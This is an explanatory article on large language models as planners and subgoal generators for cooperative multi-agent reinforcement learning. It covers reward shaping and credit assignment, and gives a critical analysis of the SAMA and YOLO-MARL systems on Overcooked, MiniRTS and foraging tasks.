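# Large language models as planners and subgoal generators for multi-agent reinforcement learning teams

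## Why teams of learning agents need subgoals or shaped rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once by trial and error. Each agent is a program that observes part of an environment, chooses actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In cooperative MARL, all the agents share one reward. For example, two simulated cooks might earn 20 points for each soup they serve and nothing for anything else. Such a reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only when the team has completed all or a large part of the task. Teams that learn from sparse rewards often fail to discover how to work together.

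Developers of such systems have long used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps. Since 2023, some researchers have instead tried using a large language model as a planner. The model takes a description of the task and a summary of the current state and produces subgoals, roles or skill choices for the agents, while policies trained by reinforcement learning still choose the individual moves. It is hard to establish whether dividing the task in words coordinates a team better than hand-designed rewards do, because those rewards range from excellent to harmful.

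### The cooperative setting

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2026) sets out in full in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has a state s that the agents do not see directly. At every step, each agent i receives a local observation oᵢ and chooses an action aᵢ using only its own history hᵢ of observations and actions. Given the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the environment moves to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and the team receives one reward, R(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions from histories. Solving the problem means finding one policy per agent that together maximise the team's expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

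The private histories make this search enormous. In Amato's example, four agents each have four actions and five possible observations over ten steps, and the number of possible joint policies has more than 23 million digits.

Most algorithms cope by using centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm can use any available information, including the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. QMIX and MAPPO, which serve as learners or baselines in most experiments with language model planners, both work this way.

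QMIX gives each agent a network that estimates a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every action the agent could take. During training, a mixing network combines these values into one estimate for the team, and the algorithm adjusts all the networks until the team estimate fits the rewards the team earns. The weights of the mixing network cannot be negative, so the team estimate never falls when an individual value rises. If every agent takes its own highest-valued action, the team therefore takes the joint action with the highest team estimate, and the agents no longer need the mixing network after training. Because of this constraint, however, QMIX can misjudge tasks in which the right action for one agent depends on what another agent does at the same moment.

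MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) learns the policies directly. Each agent has an actor, a network that turns its history into action probabilities, though the agents often share one. A central critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The update raises the probability of the actions the agents took if the reward that follows is higher than predicted, and lowers it if the reward is lower. A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

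### Credit assignment

Suppose a counter divides a kitchen. The left cook can reach the onions and the dishes, and the right cook can reach the pot and the serving hatch, so the left cook has to pass onions and dishes across the counter. A soup takes three onions. Both cooks start by acting at random, and the only reward is 20 points for a served soup.

Suppose the cooks serve a soup by luck and earn 20 points. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action, at which moment, earned those points. It is hard partly because the reward is delayed. The left cook may have put the first onion on the counter a hundred steps earlier, amid many collisions with walls. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 20 points are worth about 7.3 at the step where the cook put down the onion, and slightly more one step later, when the same cook bumped into a wall. The learner can tell which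 action helped only after many more soups, all of which involve the onion but only some of which involve the bump.

The rest of the difficulty comes from having more than one agent. Both cooks receive the same 20 points, whoever did the work. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents cannot use a single shared reward to tell a helpful action from a teammate's unhelpful one at the same time. One result is the lazy agent problem, in which some agents stop contributing because they get the reward anyway. An agent also has trouble telling a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment. The left cook can pass an onion at the right moment and get no reward because the right cook was trying something else.

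Some methods directly address how to divide credit among agents. A difference reward gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. COMA, an influential algorithm from 2018, uses its critic to estimate something similar. It compares the value of the action an agent took with the average value of the actions it might have taken, holding the teammates' actions fixed. But these methods divide up rewards the team has already received, so they help little when a team has never served a soup and therefore has no reward to divide.

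Random exploration may not produce that first soup in a reasonable time. Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) explain in *CM3* that the benefit of cooperating may appear only in a small region of the state space, which agents rarely reach if they cannot yet make progress on their own part of the task. For example, a left cook who has learned to pass onions doesn't help a right cook who hasn't learned to put them in pots. A sparse-reward team therefore needs some signal before its first success, which designers have supplied as extra reward or as smaller goals.

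### Shaping the reward by hand

Reward shaping replaces the task reward r with r + F, where F is the designer's addition. The obvious choice for F is a bonus for a useful event, such as picking up a dish, but such bonuses are easy to get wrong. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot soon earns more from touching the ball than from scoring, so it keeps touching the ball and never tries to score. Similarly, if every dish pickup earns a cook 3 points and putting the dish back carries no penalty, a cook who alternates between the two for 400 steps collects 600 points, the same as for thirty soups.

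Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is immune to this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is, and pays the discounted change in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Give the cook a potential of 3 while holding a dish and 0 otherwise. Picking up the dish now pays 3γ, and putting it back costs 3. The cost comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 3γ and the cycle earns exactly nothing. The general argument takes one line. Along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

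[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. With bounded potentials and γ below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same constant and the best policy stays the best. (If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, a term for the final state also remains, and designers usually remove it by setting the potential there to zero.) Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy.

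A team has no single agent whose best policy could be preserved, so the guarantee for teams concerns Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can increase its own return by changing its policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based shaping neither creates nor destroys these equilibria, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the telescoping argument applies to the remaining agent as before. Shaping shifts the return of each of its possible policies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best response does not change.

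This guarantee is weaker than it looks, since a cooperative task can have several equilibria and some are much worse than others. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch worth 9 points or to a branch where both agents must choose the same action. Matching earns 10 points and mismatching loses 10. Without shaping, agents using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action values, settled on the 10-point solution in 72% of cases. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured the mismatch lowered it to 0%, and the agents took the safe branch instead, which is also an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then tried plain bonuses for entering certain states, with the largest bonus on the mismatch. Those agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the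 original game.

The game has six states, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger tasks, but the mechanism behind them does generalise. Devlin and Kudenko proved that, for learners of this kind, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table of values at Φ instead of at zero. The potential is an initial estimate of which states are worth visiting. A bad estimate only slows down a lone agent that explores enough, but in a team it changes what every other agent experiences and can leave the whole team permanently in a worse equilibrium.

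The theorem leaves the hard part to the designer, who has to know which states are promising. An early approach took that knowledge from a plan. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko generated potentials for several learners from STRIPS, a formal notation that describes each action by its preconditions and effects, but someone still had to write the STRIPS description. An automatically generated potential may also change during training, which the original proofs did not allow for. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended both guarantees to that case, which matters for any planner that revises its subgoals during learning.

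Urgun and Gungor (2026) observe in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* that, in practice, most designers reward specific events instead of using a potential function. The built-in shaping in Overcooked, a widely used cooking simulator, gives 3 points for placing an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Urgun and Gungor note that in version 1.1.0 cooking can start before the recipe is complete, and that the soup bonus is given whether or not anyone ordered the soup. An agent can therefore cook a single onion, put it on a dish and collect up to 11 points for a soup with no delivery value.

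With more than one agent, the designer must also decide who gets each event bonus. Overcooked credits each bonus to the cook who performed the action, so in the divided kitchen the cook who passes the onions receives nothing for them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary agent-specific bonuses may encourage free-riding or lock in bad conventions, and Urgun and Gungor found that the allocation alone can determine whether two cooks learn to cooperate.

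### Dividing the task into subgoals

The alternative to rewarding progress is to give each agent a smaller task. A subgoal is an intermediate result that one agent has to reach on the way to the team's goal, such as "three onions in the pot". The agent needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the subgoal as an extra input and selects actions to reach it. Subgoals shorten the wait between an action and its reward. They also assign each task to a particular agent, which a shared reward cannot do.

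Subgoals and shaped rewards overlap. Most systems train an agent to reach its subgoal by rewarding it for getting there, and that reward can be potential-based. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent its own task, written as a finite automaton, and rewards the team only once all the tasks are complete. Each agent's potential indicates whether it has finished its own task. Without this shaping, the agents no longer learned optimal policies. The shaping rewarded agents for completing the tasks that the decomposition defined, so anyone comparing subgoals with shaped rewards has to specify which part of a system they are testing.

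For a long time, people wrote the subgoals by hand. Amato describes work from 2001 in which the agents share a hand-made task hierarchy and coordinate only at designated cooperative subtasks near the top. In a later system, Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, a manager agent picks subgoals from a hand-designed set and sends them to worker agents, which earn a separate reward for reaching them. CM3 starts from goals that the designer has already assigned. Each agent first learns to reach its goal alone in the environment, then learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues report that CM3 learned significantly faster than COMA in all their test environments and faster than QMIX in four out of five. They say that finding and assigning the goals is a separate problem, which CM3 does not address.

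Several later methods try to learn the division of labour from experience:

- ROMA, built on QMIX, computes a role for each agent from its observations and uses the role to generate part of that agent's network. Additional training terms push roles to be recognisable from behaviour and distinct from one another.
- LDSA learns a vector for each of a fixed number of subtasks and lets agents choose among them according to their abilities, with a term that discourages constant switching.
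- MASER takes its subgoals from the team's own past. It picks stored observations to which its current value estimates give a high score, and rewards the agents for getting closer to them.

A common complaint is that subgoals learned in this way often have little to do with the task. This is unsurprising, because agents can satisfy the training objectives by taking on distinct, recognisable roles that do nothing to complete it. MASER does tie its subgoals to estimated value, but before the first success, when the team most needs guidance, those estimates contain almost no information about the task. Amato writes that MASER can do well on sparse-reward tasks, though its choice of goals "can sometimes be poor". He also warns more generally that goals and additional rewards can bias learning and make a method perform worse than the plain algorithm it builds on, so he advises trying a standard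 method first.

### What a language model could add

Methods that learn subgoals lack everyday knowledge, such as the fact that soup needs onions in a pot before it needs a dish. Large language models have learned many such facts from their training text. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) gives this general knowledge, and the ability to apply it to a new task without retraining, as a main reason for using them. Language is also convenient for dividing up work, since a sentence such as "you pass the onions, I watch the pot" assigns two roles at once. SAMA, the first full system in which a language model divides a task between learning agents, was developed in response to the complaint about irrelevant subgoals.

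The language model's output can be used at three stages. Before training, the model can write code, such as a reward function or a scripted plan, which the learner then uses without calling the model again. During training, it can supply goals or rewards. Amato describes a system called LLM-MCA in which the model takes the record of an episode and returns a numerical credit for each agent at each step. Execution stays decentralised because the model is not used after training. During play, the model can issue instructions, which lets it react to events but requires repeated calls while the agents act. If a central planner sees the whole team's state and assigns work to every agent, execution is also no longer decentralised. Amato makes the same point about older manager-and-worker systems.

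A planner that takes the current state as input also depends on state translation, which turns the numbers describing an environment into text or labelled fields. A person usually writes this translation by hand, along with the prompt that explains the rules, and so decides which facts the model receives. A system with no hand-designed reward can therefore still contain a good deal of human design.

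### Three shared test environments

Overcooked puts two simulated cooks in a small grid kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, cook soups and serve them within a time limit. By default, it gives bonuses for events involving ingredients, dishes and soups, but an experimenter can switch these off to leave only the reward for deliveries.

Level-Based Foraging places agents and food on a grid and gives each a numerical level. Agents can collect a piece of food only if the levels of those loading it together add up to at least the food's level. The environment rewards agents for collecting food and has no built-in shaping, so Urgun and Gungor hand-designed a baseline that rewards an agent for getting closer to the nearest food.

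The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) pits a small army against the built-in scripted opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent with a limited field of view controls each unit. The default reward is shaped, with points for damage and kills as well as for victory. SMAC also has a sparse setting that rewards only the result of the battle, so comparisons on SMAC are hard to interpret without knowing which reward the learners received.

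## SAMA: a language model divides a task between agents

SAMA, short for Semantically Aligned task decomposition in MARL, was an early system to go all the way from a description of a game to the actions of a learning team. A language model proposes a goal for the team, splits it into one subgoal per agent and assigns the subgoals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning then carry them out. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models*, present SAMA as a way to avoid the irrelevant subgoals that learned methods such as ROMA and MASER produce, and to reduce the very large number of training samples those methods need.

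The system changed considerably between its first release in May 2023 and a revision later that year. At first, Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and wrote by hand both the description of each game and the scripts that turned its state into sentences. In the revision, they switched to GPT-4, had the language model do much of this preparation, and added most of the tests of individual components. Both versions cover the same two games, Overcooked and a small strategy game called MiniRTS.

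### From a game to a prompt

In the revised system, the language model first writes a task manual by extracting the rules and aim of the game from the research paper that introduced the environment. State translation relies on the environment's code, which shows what each number in a state or action stands for.

The model also lists the objects that agents can interact with, such as onions, plates and pots, and later prompts restrict goals to these objects. When Li and colleagues removed this list and let the model propose goals directly from the manual, performance dropped significantly. They explain that the subgoals then contained a lot of redundant information, which made it harder for the policies to learn to follow them.

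Overcooked suits this approach unusually well, and Li and colleagues say that is partly why they chose it. Its state converts easily into text, and it shows directly whether an agent has completed a subgoal. However, their sample states include a finished but unplated soup on the bar between the two rooms, although according to the manual, a chef brings the plate to the pot.

### One assignment in Forced Coordination

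Forced Coordination is Overcooked's version of the divided kitchen described earlier, with two pots in the right room. Its prompt begins with the manual, which describes the map and the rules. In the manual, the pots are called "crafting tables" and the counter between the rooms is called a "shared bar". A soup cooks for 20 seconds, and each chef can carry only one onion at a time.

The prompt then gives the current state, in which there are no onions in the pots or on the bar. It also includes instructions to reason step by step and one worked example. There is no soup, so the team's goal is to make one, which takes three onions that all have to cross the bar. Since the bar is empty, the chef on the right has nothing to carry yet. That chef's subgoal is therefore to go to the bar and wait, while the other chef's is to take an onion from the storage room to the bar.

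In a separate prompt, the language model is asked to assign one subgoal to each chef. The prompt includes the status of both chefs, which makes SAMA a central planner. Here, Chef A is idle in the left room and Chef B is idle in the right room. Only Chef A can reach the onions, so A fetches one and B waits. Li and colleagues separate the team goal from the subgoals because they expect a model trained on human text to resemble people, who are generally better at devising a strategy for a whole group than at writing the best instructions for each member.

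From here on, reinforcement learning takes over. Each chef i has a goal-conditioned policy

π(aᵢ | oᵢ, z, gᵢ)

which gives the probability of action aᵢ when the chef sees the grid oᵢ and receives the manual z and the subgoal gᵢ. The policy uses EMMA, an existing network that connects text with objects on a grid. EMMA encodes a description of each object with BERT, a small older language model whose weights stay fixed, and puts the result in the cell where the object stands. A further layer reads the last few grids and outputs a probability for every cell. The chosen cell is where the chef should move. Li and colleagues altered the map so that moving to an object also operates it, which removes the need for a separate "pick up" action.

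Chef A moves to the storage room, takes an onion and carries it to the bar. The planner can then assign B the subgoal of carrying the onion to a pot while A fetches the next one.

This exchange shows what decomposition could add to Overcooked's built-in bonuses, which give the left cook nothing for passing an onion. In SAMA, passing the onion is A's whole task, so A succeeds or fails immediately, regardless of what B does later. Waiting at the bar can also be a task that an agent succeeds at, although no bonus for handling food would reward it.

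However, the opening assignment is the worked example in the prompt, so a person had already solved the first move of the game for the model. Li and colleagues also adapted the map description and the examples to each layout. This is a modest amount of work, and they found that three examples per prompt helped no more than one, but it still supplies task knowledge by hand, much as a shaped reward does.

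### Training the policies on generated subgoals

Calling a large model throughout training would be slow and expensive, so SAMA first has the language model generate subgoals for a wide range of states. Li and colleagues collect these in a dataset and use it to train the goal-conditioned policies with MAPPO before the language model directs any game. During play, the language model generates subgoals for the current state and the trained policies follow them. SAMA periodically adds new states and their subgoals to the dataset for further training.

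Training also requires a way to tell whether an agent has reached its subgoal. In the revised system, the language model writes a short function that returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For example, the function for placing an onion in a pot returns 1 if the ingredient is valid and the pot is not full.

Overcooked's built-in shaping gives 3 points for almost exactly the same event. SAMA therefore still uses event rewards, but a language model writes them, and each one counts only while the agent has the matching subgoal. This condition should make it harder for an agent to collect the same reward repeatedly, since the planner moves the agent on to another subgoal.

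Li and colleagues compared these functions with ones written by people. The model's versions did slightly worse in Overcooked and about equally well in MiniRTS. The researchers attribute the difference to how directly a subgoal translates into a check. In MiniRTS, checking which buildings and units exist is usually enough. In Overcooked, a subgoal such as moving onions from the storage room to a pot mentions the storage room, but the check only needs to test whether the pot holds one more onion than before.

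At least one of the MiniRTS functions also had a flaw. The printed code for building a given number of units returns 1 as soon as one new unit of the right type appears, so an order for four spearmen would count as complete after the first.

This is the closest that the SAMA experiments come to directly comparing reward functions written by a model with those written by a person, and the person's functions did at least as well in both games. The comparison does not test the decomposition, because both sets of functions served the same subgoals.

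### Replanning after a failure

If the completion function returns 1, the planner moves on. If it returns 0, SAMA starts what Li and colleagues call self-reflection, in which the language model receives the failed plan and the state, identifies what went wrong, and plans again.

The Overcooked prompt illustrates this with a mistake in a divided kitchen. The bar is empty, and the planner has assigned Chef A to bring an onion to the bar and Chef B to carry an onion from the bar to a pot. Each subgoal makes sense by itself, but B has nothing to carry. The model has to identify whether the error was in dividing the goal or in assigning the subgoals. Here it was in dividing the goal, because swapping the chefs would not help. The model then generates new subgoals, and the prompt forbids repeating the ones that failed.

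In the MiniRTS example, the planner orders a second barracks, although the game permits only one building of each type. The worked correction replaces that order but does not flag the order for four spearmen as a mistake, even though the enemy has five swordsmen, which beat spearmen. A model that imitates this example learns to look for broken rules more than for bad tactics.

To try the new plan, SAMA resets the environment and replays the earlier operations to restore the state before the faulty subgoal. It allows up to three such trials. Li and colleagues exclude these trials from the measured performance.

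A chef who spends 50 steps on an impossible subgoal would normally lose them from a 400-step game. SAMA restores those steps, so its score describes a team that can undo its failures without losing time. Undoing them requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so the procedure would not work for a team of physical robots.

The benefit was also large. Li and colleagues varied the number of trials and found that reflection clearly improved performance in both games, though generally only when they allowed more than one trial. They take this as evidence that the model can correct its own mistakes. The result partly supports that, since a retry with the same bad plan would fail again. But some of the gain may come from having extra attempts, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A test in which the game kept running during reflection would have shown how much the corrections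 help a team that cannot undo its mistakes.

### Results in Overcooked

Li and colleagues tested SAMA on five layouts. Forced Coordination is the only one in which neither cook can make a soup alone. The others mostly reward the cooks for dividing the work efficiently and staying out of each other's way. The score was the average reward over 400 steps, with ten random seeds.

Four of the baselines came from earlier work on Overcooked and used PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which MAPPO is based:

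- Self-play trains a policy by pairing it with copies of itself.
- Population-based training (PBT) trains several agents together and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.
- Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains an agent with a varied pool of partners, including partly trained ones.
- COLE builds up a population by looking for partners with whom its agents cooperate badly.

The remaining baselines were the learned subgoal methods MASER, LDSA and ROMA.

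SAMA came close to the best baseline, and sometimes exceeded it, with about a tenth of the training samples. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported between a fifth and a tenth. The learned subgoal methods performed poorly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding self-play or population training might improve those methods considerably, but would require even more training data.

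The near-best reward is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Li and colleagues scored FCP and COLE on play with their own copies, while both methods aim at cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The ten seeds also may not show how reliably SAMA's training succeeds. Li and colleagues describe keeping the network that scored highest in validation games and then running it on test games with ten seeds. If the seeds varied only the test games, they show only how consistently that one network plays.

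The comparison's implications for hand-designed rewards depend on the rewards used to train the baselines. Li and colleagues describe the reward as 20 points per soup and give no shaping setting for any baseline. But they trained self-play and PBT with the public code from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 work on Overcooked. The standard settings for those experiments include the built-in bonuses, which fade to zero during training, so these two baselines probably had hand-shaped rewards, at least early on. The learned subgoal methods ran on their original code, which was not written for Overcooked, and they may well have learned from the delivery reward alone.

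If that is right, SAMA roughly matched agents with hand-shaped rewards while using far less experience, and it beat agents that learned subgoals without those rewards. That would be only weak evidence for decomposing tasks in language, because SAMA also differed from the baselines in having a pretrained text encoder, its own completion rewards and retries. Li and colleagues describe the simplified action space only for SAMA, and if the baselines kept the standard actions, some of the reduction in experience did not come from language.

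A cleaner test would compare SAMA with its own network trained on the built-in bonuses without a planner, but Li and colleagues don't report one. In the published abstract, they claim better sample efficiency only over other subgoal methods, and the Overcooked results support that claim much better than they support any claim about hand-shaped rewards.

### Results in MiniRTS

MiniRTS comes from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019), which describes it as easy for people to learn but hard for machines. Players gather resources, construct buildings, train units and try to destroy the enemy on a randomly generated map, much of which they cannot see. The choice of units matters because each type beats some types and loses to others. According to the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, swordsmen beat spearmen but lose to cavalry,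 and all three beat archers.

The original game has one player per side, so Li and colleagues split the player's units between two agents. They also changed the scripted opponent so that it picks two types of army unit per game. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

The main baseline was RED, a method introduced in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that trains a policy to follow plain-language commands by combining reinforcement learning with imitation of human play. RED received its commands from an oracle, a hand-written script that has access to which units the enemy is building and orders the units that beat them. Li and colleagues measured win rates over 100 test games and repeated this with three seeds. RED with the oracle won most often, SAMA came close, and ROMA did much worse.

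The comparison between SAMA and RED isolates the effect of the planner. Both started from RED's pretrained policy and received the same further training on the oracle's commands. They differed only at test time, when a language model generated the commands for SAMA and the script generated them for RED. The hand-written planner did slightly better.

Li and colleagues also helped the language model by designing its prompts around the true composition of the enemy army, which the agents cannot fully see. Given that information and the table of which unit beats which, the planner mostly has to look up the right counter. It does this only early in the game, while the agents build up their army, and afterwards it directs the policy to act on its own. SAMA's near-match with the oracle shows that GPT-4 can do this lookup almost as well as a script, but not that it can infer what an unseen opponent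 is doing or coordinate two agents in battle.

ROMA's poor result is even weaker evidence about decomposition. ROMA doesn't take language commands, so it could not use RED's pretrained policy and had to learn the game from scratch. SAMA used that policy, but its sample count excludes all the human play and training that went into it.

### Which parts of the system matter

Li and colleagues also tested whether the policies follow the planner. A policy could learn to play well while ignoring its subgoals, and the planner would then not explain its performance. As they replaced more of the planner's subgoals with random ones, performance fell in both games. The content of the subgoals therefore matters, but the test doesn't show whether they need to come from a language model. Performance would presumably also fall if sensible subgoals written by a person were replaced with random ones.

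Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 caused a large drop in performance. Both models are several generations old, so a current model may make far fewer of the planning errors that made reflection necessary, and some of the components that handle those errors may no longer be needed.

Two further experiments replaced only the step that proposes the team goal with planners developed for single agents in Minecraft. DEPS writes the whole sequence of goals at the start and revises it after failures. It did worse than SAMA, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater chance of error in a long plan. Plan4MC picks one goal at a time by searching a graph of skills prepared in advance, and it did slightly better than SAMA. Planning one goal at a time therefore seems to help, but the system did not need a language model to choose goals freely, since a conventional search worked at least as well.

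In a version of MiniRTS with three agents, each controlling a third of the units, SAMA's win rate did not fall significantly, which is mild evidence that the method works with larger teams. The prompts again used the true enemy units, and the opponent now picked three unit types, so the task still divided neatly into one unit type per agent.

SAMA failed most clearly on a two-agent version of FrozenLake, a grid game in which each agent must reach a target without falling through holes in the ice. The other language model planners couldn't solve it either. The agents observe only their own and each other's coordinates, so they have to learn where the holes are by falling in and remembering. General knowledge of how kitchens or armies work doesn't help on this map, and the planner can't plan a route around the holes because the state description it uses to write subgoals doesn't include them.

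## YOLO-MARL: a plan written once as code before training

SAMA needs a language model throughout play. *YOLO-MARL* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses one only before training, hence the name, which stands for "You Only LLM Once". The model writes a short Python program, called a planning function, that gives each agent a target in any state of the game. The learner runs this program at every training step and adds a small bonus for each agent whose action fits its target. After training, the agents need neither the model nor the program. Zhuang and colleagues report that the model costs less than a dollar per environment.

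Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *LAMARL*, except that their language model writes a preliminary policy and a reward function. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) classifies both systems as one-time uses of a language model.

### How the model writes the plan

The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, first writes a strategy in plain language. Its prompt describes the game and its rules, lists the tasks an agent can have, and outlines what a strategy should cover. For Level-Based Foraging, the prompt explains that two agents must pick up two pieces of food and have to load each piece together. The possible tasks are going to food 0, going to food 1 and picking up.

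The second prompt is for the planning function. It contains the strategy and the code of a state interpretation function, which is YOLO-MARL's form of state translation. A raw foraging observation is a row of unlabelled numbers. The interpretation function, which the researchers supply, sorts them into a position and a level for each agent and each piece of food. The model sees the function's code but no actual states, and the code shows which labelled fields a planning function can use.

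Zhuang and colleagues print one of the resulting functions for foraging, which is very simple. It sends both agents to the piece of food closest to either of them. Once an agent is next to the food, the function changes that agent's task to picking up the food.

### One assignment on a foraging grid

During training, the learner receives the reward

R = r + Σᵢ Δrᵢ

where r is the environment's own reward. Δrᵢ equals a bonus r′ if agent i's action fits its task and a penalty p′, a negative number, if it does not. More than one action can fit. If the food lies to the south-west, for example, moving south and moving west both count. For QMIX in foraging, Zhuang and colleagues used a bonus and a penalty of about 0.02 each, so r′ = 0.02 and p′ = −0.02.

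Suppose agent A stands at column 1, row 3 of an 8 × 8 grid, with rows counted from the bottom, and agent B stands at column 6, row 4. Food X is at column 3, row 3, and food Y is at column 6, row 7. A is two cells from X, which is the shortest distance between any agent and any food, so the planning function sends both agents to X. If each piece of food is worth 0.5, a perfect run looks like this:

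| Step | A's task and action | B's task and action | r | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to X: east | Go to X: west | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Pick up: load (fails) | Go to X: west | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Pick up: load (fails) | Go to X: south | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Pick up: load | Pick up: load | 0.5 | 0.54 |

With the original reward alone, the team would earn nothing until step 4. The plan also specifies which food to collect. Y is slightly closer to B than X is, but if B heads north towards Y at step 1, the team's extra reward is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.

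That sum also shows a weakness of adding up the individual bonuses before they reach the learner, as YOLO-MARL does. A made the right move, but the team still earned nothing. The planning function checks which agent followed its task, but the shared reward discards this information, so the learner has to work out again how much credit each agent deserves.

The agents also never see their tasks. SAMA gives the subgoal to the policy as an input, but a YOLO-MARL agent has to learn behaviour that fits the plan from its observations alone. This is feasible in foraging because each agent can see the whole grid. The interpretation function reads only the first agent's observation and treats any food missing from it as already collected. Zhuang and colleagues did not test a game in which the plan depends on something an individual agent cannot see.

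### Why the plan is a shaped reward

YOLO-MARL is a form of reward shaping in which a language model chooses the targets. The shaping is not potential-based, so it may change which policies are best.

Suppose B takes one step towards X and one step back. The step towards X earns r′ and the step back earns p′, so the loop earns r′ + p′ and leaves B where it started. It pays whenever the bonus is larger than the penalty. In foraging with QMIX the two are about equal, and the loop earns nothing before discounting. But for MADDPG on a navigation task with three agents, Zhuang and colleagues list a bonus of about 0.2 and a penalty of about 0.1, so each loop earns about 0.1. (MADDPG is an older algorithm in which each agent has its own actor, along with a critic that sees every agent's observations and actions during training.)

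Equal amounts do not solve the problem, because YOLO-MARL rewards an action whether or not it changes anything. At steps 2 and 3 of the example, A tries to load X alone and fails, but still receives 0.02 each time. A can repeat this for as long as B stays away. If B meanwhile steps back and forth for a net reward of zero, the team gains about 0.02 for every step it wastes. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing both pieces of food by one step reduces the return by only about 0.01. The trained team can therefore get a higher return by delaying, provided it collects the food before time runs out. Zhuang and colleagues rightly evaluated the agents on the environment's own reward, but a total that counts food collected would not show whether a team took longer than necessary.

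Writing the planning function only once does have an advantage for QMIX, because the reward shaping stays fixed. QMIX stores past experience with its rewards and learns from it repeatedly, so if the shaping changes, the stored rewards no longer match the current ones. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) had a small language model reset the weights of a shaped reward before every episode of the same navigation task. QMIX's success rate fell from 74.4% without shaping to 15.2%. Smoothing the changes raised it to 86.7%.

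### Results in foraging and navigation

In the foraging task, Zhuang and colleagues used two agents and two pieces of food, and the agents had to load each piece together. They trained three algorithms with and without the plan, using three random seeds. The table gives the mean return during training, with a maximum possible value of about 1.

| Learner | 0.2 million steps | 0.4 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
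|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| QMIX with plan | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MADDPG | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| MADDPG with plan | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| MAPPO | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MAPPO with plan | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The plan roughly doubled QMIX's final return and raised MADDPG's by 38%. MAPPO solved the task with or without the plan, but with the plan it had nearly done so after 0.2 million steps. Because a language model may write a different function each time, Zhuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separately generated functions. With these functions, QMIX's return rose from 0.36 to 0.95 and MADDPG's from 0.29 to 0.47, so the benefit does not depend on a single generated function.

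However, the choice of algorithm mattered more than the plan. Plain MAPPO did almost as well after 0.4 million steps as QMIX with the plan did after 2 million. Someone who only wanted to solve this task could have switched algorithms and skipped the language model. A harder version would have been a better test. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine standard algorithms on foraging and other games, and none learned the foraging task when three or more agents all had to load together.

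The navigation task was simple spread, from a set of small two-dimensional games called the Multi-Agent Particle Environment. A team has to cover as many landmarks as it has agents, without collisions, and the planning function assigns each agent a landmark. The plan improved the mean return as follows:

- With three agents, QMIX gained 7.66% and MADDPG gained 8.8%.
- With four agents, QMIX gained 2.4% and MADDPG gained 18.09%.

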